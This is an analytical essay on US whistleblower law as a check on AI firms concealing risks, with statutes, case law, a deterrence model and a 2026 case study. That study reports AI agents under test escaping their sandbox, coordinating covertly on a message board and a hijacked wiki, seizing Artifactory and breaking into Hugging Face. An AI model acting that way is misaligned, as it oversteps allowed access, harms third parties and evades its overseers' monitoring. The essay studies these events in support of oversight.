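# Whistleblower Protections as a Legal Check on Concealment of AI Risks

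## Who knows about AI hazards, and what US law protected before AI-specific statutes

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that forbids employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing or danger at work. American legislators have built it up since 1778, usually for one industry or one kind of misconduct at a time. Recently they have begun to apply it to the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Senators from both parties introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and California enacted SB 53, which includes such protections, that September. These measures target concealment, meaning a firm's decision not to tell regulators, affected parties or the public about a danger it knows of. Whether they can work depends first on what employees know that nobody else does.

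### What employees see first

Developers find out what a model can do by testing it. Staff give an unreleased model tasks such as finding flaws in software or explaining how to grow a pathogen, use prompts to try to get past its safeguards, and log what happens. Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards therefore first show up in internal test results. If a model under development gets into a system it was supposed to stay out of, the evidence is likewise a log file on the company's own machines.

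*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that an AI model can be dangerous before it is released. Thieves could steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a system that the company uses only internally. Developers could misuse it, and a sufficiently capable model might copy itself off company hardware during training. New capabilities also sometimes surprise the people who trained the model. The paper discusses a hypothetical government-run project, but its argument applies to private laboratories too. Only the technical team has worked with the model at this stage, so its members are the first to know about these dangers.

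Outsiders mostly know what the developer tells them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) starts its discussion of whistleblowers from this point. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which 14 developers averaged 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they do to reduce them. Those scores are now old, and they measure how much developers publish, not whether it is true.

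Independent testing only partly closes the gap between what AI developers and outsiders know. Developers' terms of service often prohibit outside safety research, and a firm that invites testers in before release can decide how long they get and what they may publish. The federal government's only binding source of information was a 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Bullock and Arnold (2025) conclude in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that a model's creators will often be the only people with both the information and the expertise to identify its risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, argues in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that fast development widens the gap because few outsiders understand the companies' technology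 or culture.

Bommasani and colleagues also observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology, and that developers alone do not fully understand what their models may do. A single engineer has less information than the company as a whole. The case for relying on employees is therefore strongest for hazards that appear before release, or in models the company never releases, and weaker for harms that emerge once millions of people are using a product.

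### Some legal terms

Most private employees in the United States work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law forbids the reason. Whistleblower laws are exceptions that forbid retaliation, meaning firing, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or other punishment for making a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on who made it, what it says and who received it. Under the usual standard, called reasonable belief, a disclosure can be protected even if it proves wrong, as long as the person's belief was reasonable given the facts they had.

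Accident law, by contrast, makes firms pay after harm has happened. Under negligence, a firm owes compensation for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it owes compensation for the harm it caused even if it was careful. In both cases the injured person has to find out what the firm did, and a regulator who wants to prevent the harm has to find out before it happens.

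### Who may report, about what, and to whom

A whistleblower law has to specify who may report, what they may report, and to whom. Bommasani and colleagues set out the same choices for AI, using the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 as their model. A whistleblower must meet all three requirements to be protected. An employee who accurately reports a covered subject to a newspaper has no protection if the statute lists only government agencies.

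These are the main older laws that someone working on AI might have turned to:

| Law | Who may report | About what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Employees, public and private | A violation of a statute, rule or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| Tort of dismissal against public policy | Employees; details vary by state | Matters of clearly established public policy | Varies by state |
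| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of listed companies and of their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud against shareholders and related offences | A federal agency, Congress or a superior |
| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Any individual | Violations of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) | Most civilian staff of federal agencies | Illegality, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Almost anyone, including the press |
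| Federal contractor rule, 41 U.S.C. § 4712 (2013) | Employees of federal contractors and grantees | Much the same list | Congress, inspectors general, certain other officials, or the contractor's own investigators |

Suppose that in 2024 an engineer at a privately held AI company in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other machines. After reading the logs, she believes the model could break out. Her manager wants to go ahead with the next round of tests anyway, and no statute or regulation forbids them. She emails her concern to the manager, then writes to a government agency, and the company fires her.

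### California Labor Code § 1102.5

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California Labor Code § 1102.5 the most important existing whistleblower law for their employees. The law is generous in many respects. According to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), it bars retaliation even when the employer only suspects that someone may report, and it covers reports that are part of the employee's ordinary job. A court can award attorney's fees, and the employer faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee who suffered the retaliation. The legislature last amended the section in 2023, and Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026) lists that version as current.

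The engineer is an employee, and both her manager and a government agency are permitted recipients, but the subject of her report leaves her unprotected. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute, or a failure to comply with a rule or regulation. She could meet that standard even if she were honestly and reasonably mistaken about a violation, but she believes only that the test is dangerous, not that anyone has broken the law. She would not be protected for refusing to run the test either, because the section covers a refusal only where the activity would itself break the law.

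Her lawyer would look for a law that covers her complaint, and might find one. Bullock and Arnold consider a case that would be harder for the employer to defend, in which a company finds that its new model can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks, releases it with flimsy safeguards and misdescribes the test results in public. They write that after a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction, since some American criminal statutes are very broad. Before a disaster, both the illegality of the company's conduct and the employee's protection would be highly uncertain. The San Francisco engineer has a weaker legal basis for her complaint, because her company has released nothing and misled nobody.

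It would make no difference if the test broke the company's own safety policy. Bommasani and colleagues use almost this case, a release that ignores the developer's written protocol, as an example of risky but legal conduct, and they suggest that legislators consider protecting a wider range of reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected to an earlier draft in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They read the draft as tying protection to breaches of company policy, and warned that this would reward firms for having weak policies, which are harder to breach. That seems right. They also noticed that the draft never mentioned § 1102.5. The whistleblower chapter of the final version doesn't name it either, which is odd in a report written for California.

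If the engineer had been an independent contractor, § 1102.5 would not have covered her, although it does treat a firm that takes workers from a labor contractor as their employer. The section also leaves employers free to act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information, and logs from an unreleased model may well be trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but the Institute for Law & AI explains that the disclosure must be solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Without an illegal act to report, the engineer could lose her job and be sued over the documents.

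### Dismissal against public policy

Where no statute applies, a fired employee may still be able to sue under the common law, which is law made by judges. In most states, firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy is a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. Firing someone for whistleblowing to protect public safety often qualifies, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but employees and even their lawyers find it hard to predict the outcome because it depends heavily on how the court views the facts of the case.

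California's courts have reduced this uncertainty, to the engineer's disadvantage, by requiring the policy to rest on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's supreme court allowed a claim by an inspector who had complained that his employer was shipping defective aircraft parts, and it found the necessary policy in federal aviation safety regulations. Like the engineer, the inspector used expert knowledge to report a hazard before anyone had been harmed. But in 2024 there were no comparable safety rules for AI models, and if she had relied on a general appeal to public safety, her claim would probably have failed.

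### Securities law and the industry statutes

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead legislated industry by industry, often late. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes the financial whistleblower laws as responses to crises such as the collapse of the energy company Enron.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report securities fraud, mail, wire or bank fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. It applies mainly to publicly traded companies and their contractors. An engineer at Google DeepMind could invoke it because the parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but the engineer at the privately held firm in San Francisco generally could not. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added protection and cash rewards for people who report securities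 violations to the SEC. That protection extends to employees of private companies, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it does not cover employees who report only inside the company.

Neither act covers danger as such. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) describes AI staff as having to rely on patchy state laws or try to tie their concerns to securities law. For the engineer, this would mean finding a false statement to investors. If the company had told them that its sandboxes reliably contain every model it tests, she could report that claim to the SEC as possible fraud, and the law would protect her report about the claim. If the company had said nothing about its sandboxes, she would have no claim to report, so this route works worst against companies that disclose the least.

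Some industry statutes do protect reports of danger. A railroad worker who reports a hazardous safety or security condition in good faith has a federal remedy, even if they can't identify a broken rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers employers generally, but it protects complaints to the workplace safety agency, and a model that might reach the internet is not obviously a workplace hazard. Workers therefore had clearer protection for reporting a faulty railway signal than for raising concerns about an AI model.

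### "Substantial and specific danger"

Federal employees have had protection for reporting dangers since the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The Senate committee that reported on the bill explained that the law would protect, for example, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains in general terms that the agency does too little for the environment.

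Congress strengthened these rules in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) gives underreporting as one reason. Senator Carl Levin, the sponsor, cited surveys in which about 70% of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. In those surveys, the share who stayed silent for fear of reprisal rose from 20% in 1980 to 37% in 1983. The act lets employees disclose wrongdoing to almost anyone, including the press, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs. It excludes the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies, whose staff have different protections.

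The leading case on what counts as a danger, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), concerns road traffic. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that her force had too few officers, and the Interior Department removed her the next year. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal employment disputes, treated her remarks as a disagreement about budgets and held them unprotected. The Federal Circuit ruled that the Board had applied the wrong test, because a person who criticises a policy may also be disclosing a danger that the policy creates. It told the Board to consider the likelihood and timing of the harm, which bear on whether the danger is specific, and the potential consequences, which bear on whether it is substantial.

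When the case returned two years later, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit found that Chambers's statement about accidents on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway was plainly protected. She had said that accidents had increased on the parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The harm was serious, it had already happened, and she had given a cause. Her expertise in public safety helped make her belief reasonable. The court used a test from an earlier case, which asks whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that she knew or could readily find out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Her remark about the size of her budget request was not protected, because it disclosed no danger by itself.

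Reviewing earlier decisions, the court found that successful employees had shown either actual past harm or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. In one of those decisions, a designer of body armour for soldiers had complained that real mines were far more powerful than the threat in his design specification. The Board held that his complaint was protected, although he could not point to a casualty, only to a mismatch between the armour and the threat. An employee who reports that an AI sandbox was built for weaker models than the one being tested in it would be describing much the same mismatch.

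Such outcomes are hard to predict, yet an employee deciding whether to report has to judge alone, with a career at stake, whether the law will protect the disclosure. In Chambers's case, the administrative judge found none of her statements protected. On the later remand, one of the two Board members agreed and the other found several protected, and the appeals court disagreed with the Board's result. Federal News Network's *The unusual case of the Park Police firing* (2011) reported that she returned to the job in January 2011, seven years after she lost it.

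### The engineer under the danger standard

None of this directly helps the San Francisco engineer, since she does not work for the government. If she worked for a civilian federal agency that tests AI models, the Whistleblower Protection Act would cover her, but her protection would depend largely on how she wrote the report. If she said that advanced models may one day escape their developers' control, she would be in the position of the disgruntled environmental official. She would be close to the reactor engineer if she said that in several runs last week the model obtained the password to the host machine, that the machine has an internet connection, and that Monday's test will use the same setup. She would still have to show that escape was likely and that harm would probably follow, and colleagues with the same logs might disagree on both points.

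The rule for federal contractors could have covered her in her actual job. Congress created it in the defence authorisation act for 2013, and it protects employees of companies that hold federal contracts or grants; a parallel statute covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Bommasani and colleagues mention in general terms that public-sector protections may extend to private employees when the government buys AI. If her company sold its models to a civilian agency, she could argue that she had reported a substantial and specific danger. As worded, the rule requires a link to federal money or a federal contract for the other categories, such as mismanagement and violations of law, but not for danger. The company would answer that Congress meant dangers arising from the contract work, and that a test of a commercial model is unrelated to that work. She would also need to have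 written to a recipient the rule recognises, such as a member of Congress or an agency's inspector general. A state regulator probably does not qualify, and her manager counts only if investigating or addressing misconduct is part of the manager's job.

A few states apply the danger standard to private employers. New York protects some reports of danger, and since January 2025 Illinois has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The Illinois rule came too late for an engineer fired in 2024. If she had been fired a year later, she would have had a much better claim in Chicago than in San Francisco, where far more of the AI industry is.

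Even where it applies, the standard fits some AI hazards badly. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people amounts to 50 expected deaths, more than many near-certain dangers would cause. But the Federal Circuit wrote in 2008 that disclosing a danger should not be protected if the harm could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and on a strict reading the size of the harm cannot make up for a low probability. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress consider widening the contractor rule to cover a reasonable belief that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. That would easily cover the engineer. It might also cover almost anyone at an AI company who is worried about AI, including people who disclose confidential technical details to any recipient the law allows. Bullock and Arnold prefer to keep the older wording in AI legislation and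 accept that, "for better or worse", it will probably exclude reports of highly speculative future harms.

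## How the chance of a report changes a firm's decision to conceal

A whistleblower law can affect a company even if none of its employees ever reports anything. Managers deciding whether to hide a hazard have to consider how likely it is to come out anyway, and every colleague who knows about it makes that more likely. A small model with invented figures shows how much a few employees willing to report can affect the decision, and when they no longer affect it.

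### The firm's calculation

Suppose a developer's tests find a hazard in a new model. Disclosing or fixing it will cost the firm D, which includes the cost of engineering work, a delayed release and lost customers. Keeping quiet saves D, but if the hazard comes out later, the firm loses an extra L in compensation, fines, lost contracts and perhaps punitive damages.

The firm compares a certain cost with an uncertain one. Economists often start with a risk-neutral firm, which multiplies a possible loss by its probability. In an example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002), a 10% chance of owing $100,000 counts the same as a certain payment of $10,000. If P is the probability that the hazard becomes known, a risk-neutral firm conceals it when P × L is less than D.

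Both outsiders and insiders can bring the hazard to light. Let a be the chance that outsiders find it, through research or because an accident gives it away. Let n be the number of insiders who know, and q the chance that any one of them reports it. The secret lasts only if outsiders miss it, which has probability 1 − a, and every insider stays silent, which has probability (1 − q)^n if they decide independently. Therefore:

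P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − q)^n

Let D be $100 million, L $600 million, a 10% and n 20. If no employee would ever report, q is zero and P is 10%. P × L is $60 million, which is less than D, so the firm conceals. If each employee has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that all 20 stay silent drops to about 82%. P rises to 26% and P × L to about $158 million, so disclosure is cheaper.

The firm breaks even on concealment when P, the chance of a report, is one in six. If 20 people know about the risk, P reaches that level when q, each person's chance of reporting, is only about 0.4%. A law can therefore deter concealment without making any particular engineer likely to report.

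The result is just as sensitive to n. If the firm tells only three people, P × L falls to about $76 million and concealment becomes profitable again. At a q of 1%, concealment stops being profitable once the number of insiders reaches eight.

### Dependent reports and small losses

The formula assumes that each insider decides independently, but colleagues on one team read the same logs, talk to each other and fear the same manager. In the extreme case, either all 20 report or none does, so 20 insiders deter no better than one. The deterrent also fails in a milder case. Suppose there is a 1-in-20 chance that the staff trust the regulator. Each of them reports with a probability of 20% if they do, and nobody reports otherwise. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1%, but P × L is only $87 million. People may also hold back because they expect somebody else to report first, in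 which case q falls as n grows.

A large L can make this worse. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who may abuse several others, each of whom can report it. When the punishment is heavy compared with the gain from abuse, victims are more willing to report if others are likely to, and this can make their reports almost uninformative. Abuse then becomes common, and one of the paper's remedies is a smaller punishment. The result depends partly on each victim knowing only about their own case, whereas engineers who share a log have seen the same evidence. But engineers are probably also more willing to report if others are likely to, since an employer can punish one complainant more easily than ten.

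The deterrent also fails if L is too small. With 20 insiders and a q of 1%, the firm discloses only if L is above about $379 million. If L is below D, it conceals even when exposure is certain. This could realistically happen with a developer whose hazard would hold up a flagship release, since the delay alone could cost far more than $100 million. SB 53's civil penalties, at most $1 million per violation, would not raise L to D. A small firm's L may also be too low because the firm cannot pay more than it owns, even if it causes greater harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

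| Case | P | P × L | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 insiders, none would report | 10% | $60m | Conceal |
| 20 insiders, each with a 1% chance | 26% | $158m | Disclose |
| 3 insiders, each with a 1% chance | 13% | $76m | Conceal |
| 20 insiders who all report or all stay silent, 1% chance | 11% | $65m | Conceal |
| 20 insiders, 1% chance each, L of $300m | 26% | $79m | Conceal |

### The employee's decision

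The value of q depends on a decision by each employee who knows about the hazard. Suppose one of them is an engineer who holds unvested shares. Let E be the total she could lose if her employer retaliates, including the shares and her pay until she finds another job. Let r be the chance of retaliation, and s the fraction of her loss that she expects to recover in court, allowing for the chance that she loses the case. Her expected cost of reporting is then r × E × (1 − s), and she reports if getting the hazard dealt with is worth more to her than that.

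Suppose E is $2 million and r is 50%. With no legal protection, s is zero and reporting costs the employee $1 million on average. If a new law lets her expect to recover 60% of her loss, and the prospect of paying her makes the employer more careful, so that r falls to 30%, the expected cost drops to $240,000. If one employee in 1,000 would give up $1 million to expose the hazard and one in 100 would give up $240,000, the law raises q from 0.1% to 1%. For the firm with 20 insiders, this raises P × L from $71 million to $158 million, so the firm discloses.

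Those proportions are guesses, and judging whether real laws change employees' behavior this much requires evidence from other industries. The value of s is also easy to overestimate. It is zero if the law does not cover the subject of the report, as with the San Francisco engineer in 2024. Money that arrives years later may not repair a career, and Teresa Chambers waited seven years to get her job back. A court that orders a company to pay for lost shares still can't make rival laboratories hire someone they regard as a risk.

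An employee also has to believe that reporting will achieve something. *Of snitches and riches*, by the economist of law Yehonatan Givati, models cash rewards for whistleblowers. In the model, the smallest reward that deters a violation depends on the violator's gain, the whistleblower's personal cost and the likelihood that the report succeeds. That likelihood matters even where the law offers no reward. If an agency follows up only one report in four, the effective q in the example falls from 1% to 0.25%, and P × L falls to about $86 million. The firm then conceals, even though its staff are as willing to report as before.

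### Intimidation and false reports

A firm can retaliate against an employee who reports it, and it can also threaten in advance to punish anyone who does. If the threat keeps everyone silent, the firm never has to carry it out. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyse such threats in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. They point out that when a regulator acts on a report, the firm learns that there was one. The more closely the regulator's actions follow reports, the better the firm can target its threats, and a regulator who is too responsive ends up receiving no reports.

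The remedy is to make an inspection weaker evidence that someone reported. Suppose three people know about a hazard and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If the agency inspects only after a report, an inspection proves that at least one of the three reported. If it also inspects one firm in ten at random, there is only about a 23% chance that a given inspection followed a report, and each of the three can plausibly deny having made one. Random inspections also raise a. The theory also implies that the agency should sometimes not act on a report, which is hard to accept if the report concerns an imminent dangerous test.

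False reports also weaken the deterrent, because they punish firms that have concealed nothing. Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016) assumes that whistleblowers suffer personally for reporting and that a reward may encourage false reports. It finds that rewards work better than hiring more police and investigators when the risk of a false report is small. As that risk grows, the best reward does not consistently rise or fall.

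Suppose the firm faces a 10% chance that a false accusation will cost it the full $600 million, whether it discloses or conceals. Disclosure now costs $160 million in all and concealment about $202 million, so the advantage of disclosing shrinks from $58 million to $42 million. The chance of a false accusation would have to reach about 37% before concealment became the cheaper choice. Legal protection alone also gives people less reason to invent a hazard than a cash reward does, although an employee who expects to be fired for poor work might report something to gain protection. The reasonable-belief standard is meant to filter out such reports.

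### How liability changes D and L

Much of L is compensation that the firm avoids paying while the hazard stays hidden. Shavell's basic example shows how having to pay compensation leads a firm to take care. An accident causes losses of 100. Its probability is 15% if the firm takes no care, 10% if it takes moderate care at a cost of 3, and 8% if it takes great care at a cost of 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected losses gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. Under strict liability the firm faces the same totals, so it chooses moderate care.

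Strict liability gives a firm reason to take care only if victims can find out who harmed them. If they trace one accident in three to the firm, taking no care costs it 5 and taking moderate care costs it 6.3, so it takes none. An insider who can tell victims of a cyberattack which firm's model carried it out helps restore the incentive to take care. Strict liability therefore adds to L the compensation the firm would owe if exposed. It adds relatively little to D, because a firm that admits it knew about a hazard owes the same compensation as a firm that didn't know.

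The firm's knowledge matters more under negligence. If a document proves that managers knew of a danger and did nothing, the firm may be found careless in an accident it could otherwise have defended, which raises L. But D rises too, because people the product has already hurt can get the same document through disclosure. The firm could avoid both increases by never learning of the danger.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines whether liability leads firms to learn about risk. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the result that strict liability leads firms to learn as much about risk as society would want, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. To illustrate the difference, suppose a test costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of finding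 a flaw. Repairing the flaw costs $100 million, and leaving it in place causes expected harm of $300 million.

- Under strict liability, a firm that skips the test expects to pay 20% of $300 million, or $60 million. A firm that tests expects to pay $10 million plus 20% of $100 million, or $30 million. It tests.
- Under a negligence rule that judges the firm only by what it knew, skipping the test costs nothing. It does not test.
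- Under a negligence rule that treats failure to test as careless in itself, skipping the test costs $60 million again. It tests.

Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in the same year that a negligence rule could even make firms spend too much on learning about risk, since a firm that meets the standard of care escapes liability. Both papers leave out insurance, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle add. An untested firm can buy insurance at an average price, but a firm that has found a flaw may have to pay more. Because testing could raise its price, a cautious firm may prefer not to test, even under strict liability.

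Insurance may matter less for the largest AI hazards, because insurers may be unwilling to cover them. Public Citizen and three other groups sued AI developers in November 2026. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, alleges that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without insurance, a developer would have one less reason to stay ignorant, but the judgment-proof problem would remain, because the developer could not pay for such a catastrophe either.

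### Testing less, writing less down and telling fewer people

A firm that fears a report from its staff can disclose the risks, but it can also run fewer tests, keep fewer records and share results with fewer people. This is the main objection to raising q, the chance of a report, and it has solid theoretical support.

A firm's simplest response to the chance of a report is to tell fewer people. The firm that cut its insiders from 20 to three reduced the expected cost of concealment to $76 million, $24 million less than the cost of disclosure. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng reach a similar conclusion in a formal model, described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. In the model, a manager who has discovered a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. The manager shares the information when rewards for whistleblowing are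 moderate but withholds it when they are very large, which reduces reporting and leaves the defect unfixed. Zheng points to Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder tightly controlled who knew about its faulty devices, but the study contains no data.

Iwasaki (2025) finds a similar pattern in internal reporting. As external rewards rise, internal reporting first becomes more likely, then less likely, and finally stops. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) models a response at the hiring stage, where an employer may turn down a productive applicant for fear of being reported. An AI company that reasoned this way would avoid hiring the people who worry most about safety.

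All three models concern cash rewards, which can grow until reporting is more attractive than fixing the problem. Protection against retaliation only reduces what an employee stands to lose, so it is less likely to have that effect. Secrecy can also make work slower or worse, and if keeping 17 engineers uninformed costs the example firm more than $24 million in this way, it does better to disclose. To keep the result secret, the firm has to restrict access before the test, because anyone who has already read the log will know what it contains.

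Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that requiring disclosure can lead firms to test less. In their model, a firm can pay to find out how much harm its product will do. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. If disclosure is mandatory, it has to publish both, so testing is less valuable to the firm and fewer firms do it. Either rule can be better for society, and the same is true under negligence. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference, because customers expect compensation and don't need to know the risk. This last result would not apply straightforwardly to AI hazards whose victims are not customers.

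Their explanation of why hiding works also shows how to make it harder. In a simplified version, the harm from a product is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and half of all firms have tested their products. Customers can't tell an untested product from one whose maker is hiding a bad result, so they assume every silent firm's product does the average harm for that group, about $59. A firm that has found a figure above $59 therefore gains by staying silent. If 90% of firms have tested, the average rises to about $76, and only firms with a figure above that gain by hiding it. If customers know that every firm has tested, they treat silence as bad news and hiding no longer works.

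A legal duty to test answers much of the objection, because firms can no longer choose to stay ignorant and their silence becomes more suspicious. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure too. Real rules fall far short of that, as their examples show. American bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A rule about AI models would have the same trouble with a hazard that nobody had thought of when officials wrote it. But developers also have commercial reasons to test, because selling a model requires knowing what it can do.

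A duty to report hazards makes a firm's silence illegal, so an employee who reports that silence is also protected by statutes such as California's § 1102.5, which cover reports of legal violations but not of danger alone. Polinsky and Shavell's model of mandatory disclosure assumes that the state has some chance of discovering what a firm knows, for example through subpoenas and testimony under oath. An employee who comes forward tells officials whom to question. But if the duty covers only hazards the firm "knows" about, the firm can still benefit from staying ignorant. That is harder when the duty starts with a particular event, such as a model getting out of its sandbox.

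It is harder to stop firms from writing less down, because ordinary evidence law gives them a reason to do it. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in product cases have long accepted internal safety reports and risk analyses as proof of what a company knew or could foresee. It also argues that having safety logs creates a duty to act on them, by analogy with a famous case in which tugboat owners missed a storm warning because they had not fitted radios. The owners lost even though they did not have the warning, so the analogy also counts against a developer that deliberately stops keeping logs. But a court would first have to learn that the developer could have kept logs, and employees are the witnesses most likely to say so.

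### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had put them in a sandbox to keep them off the internet. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that is the main source for what its staff saw and when. The company had an obvious interest in how it described the events.

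| Date in 2026 | What happened, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run that is using the message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, a store of software packages, and take it offline |
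| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The formula assumes that a firm knows whatever its staff know. But according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it nine days earlier. If so, in June the company was failing to pass information upwards rather than concealing the hazard, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the episode that way. An employee who bypassed the on-call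 staff might have stopped the tests before the break-in by informing managers rather than threatening them with exposure. OpenAI now plans fixed triggers for escalating such warnings.

The break-in is weak evidence about whether OpenAI feared reports from its own staff. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That order is correct, but on OpenAI's timeline the company went public one day after linking the incident to the breach. The lawsuit's allegation that OpenAI discovered the incident only days after it happened is consistent with that timeline. By 20 July, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The chance of outside discovery was therefore close to 100%,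 and the model predicts disclosure at that point even if no employee would have reported the incident.

A German programming wiki provides a better test. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents, which had apparently used the site to coordinate in May and June. Nobody outside the company noticed until late August. According to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026), two researchers found the edits by searching the open web, and OpenAI had known about the May incident without disclosing it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged what had happened only afterwards.

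How long OpenAI knew is less clear. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) described weeks of secrecy, while Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, wrote in October that the company had reportedly known for months. Either way, OpenAI's silence comes much closer to concealment than the failure to pass on warnings in June. The model would predict this silence if OpenAI expected neither outsiders nor its own staff to reveal the edits. But the company may also have had no settled rule about which incidents to disclose, and Nolan reports that it has admitted it needs clearer standards. A reporting duty would help in both cases, but whistleblower protection would help more in the first.

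Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in becoming public, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Around the start of October, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to unwanted activity by its agents. By then the attorneys general of Alabama and California had subpoenaed the company. A subpoena raises the chance that incidents already on file will come out, and a firm may also lose less by admitting to something its rivals have just admitted. Both effects would make disclosure more attractive in the model, but the timing alone does not prove that either led to these disclosures.

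In these accounts, victims, outside researchers and the companies themselves brought incidents to light, not employees. Confidential reports to an agency would not show up in the news, so insiders may have played an unseen part. That autumn, OpenAI's staff saw the company dismiss three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom it accused of mishandling confidential information. The researchers dispute this. It isn't publicly known what they shared or with whom, and Nolan thinks they are unlikely to qualify for whistleblower protection, since the alleged recipient was a private safety organisation. But Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who examined the Hugging Face incident. A colleague deciding whether to report the next incident might well raise her estimate of r, whatever the real reason for the firings.

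## Confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements

A contract can keep an employee quiet without anyone having to retaliate against her. AI companies have used four kinds of contract terms that do this, each of which restricts something different.

Suppose the San Francisco engineer has signed all four. Her confidentiality agreement forbids her to share the company's non-public information, such as the sandbox logs, with outsiders, but it lets her tell them that she thinks the company is reckless. Her nondisparagement agreement forbids that criticism, even if she relies only on what the company has published.

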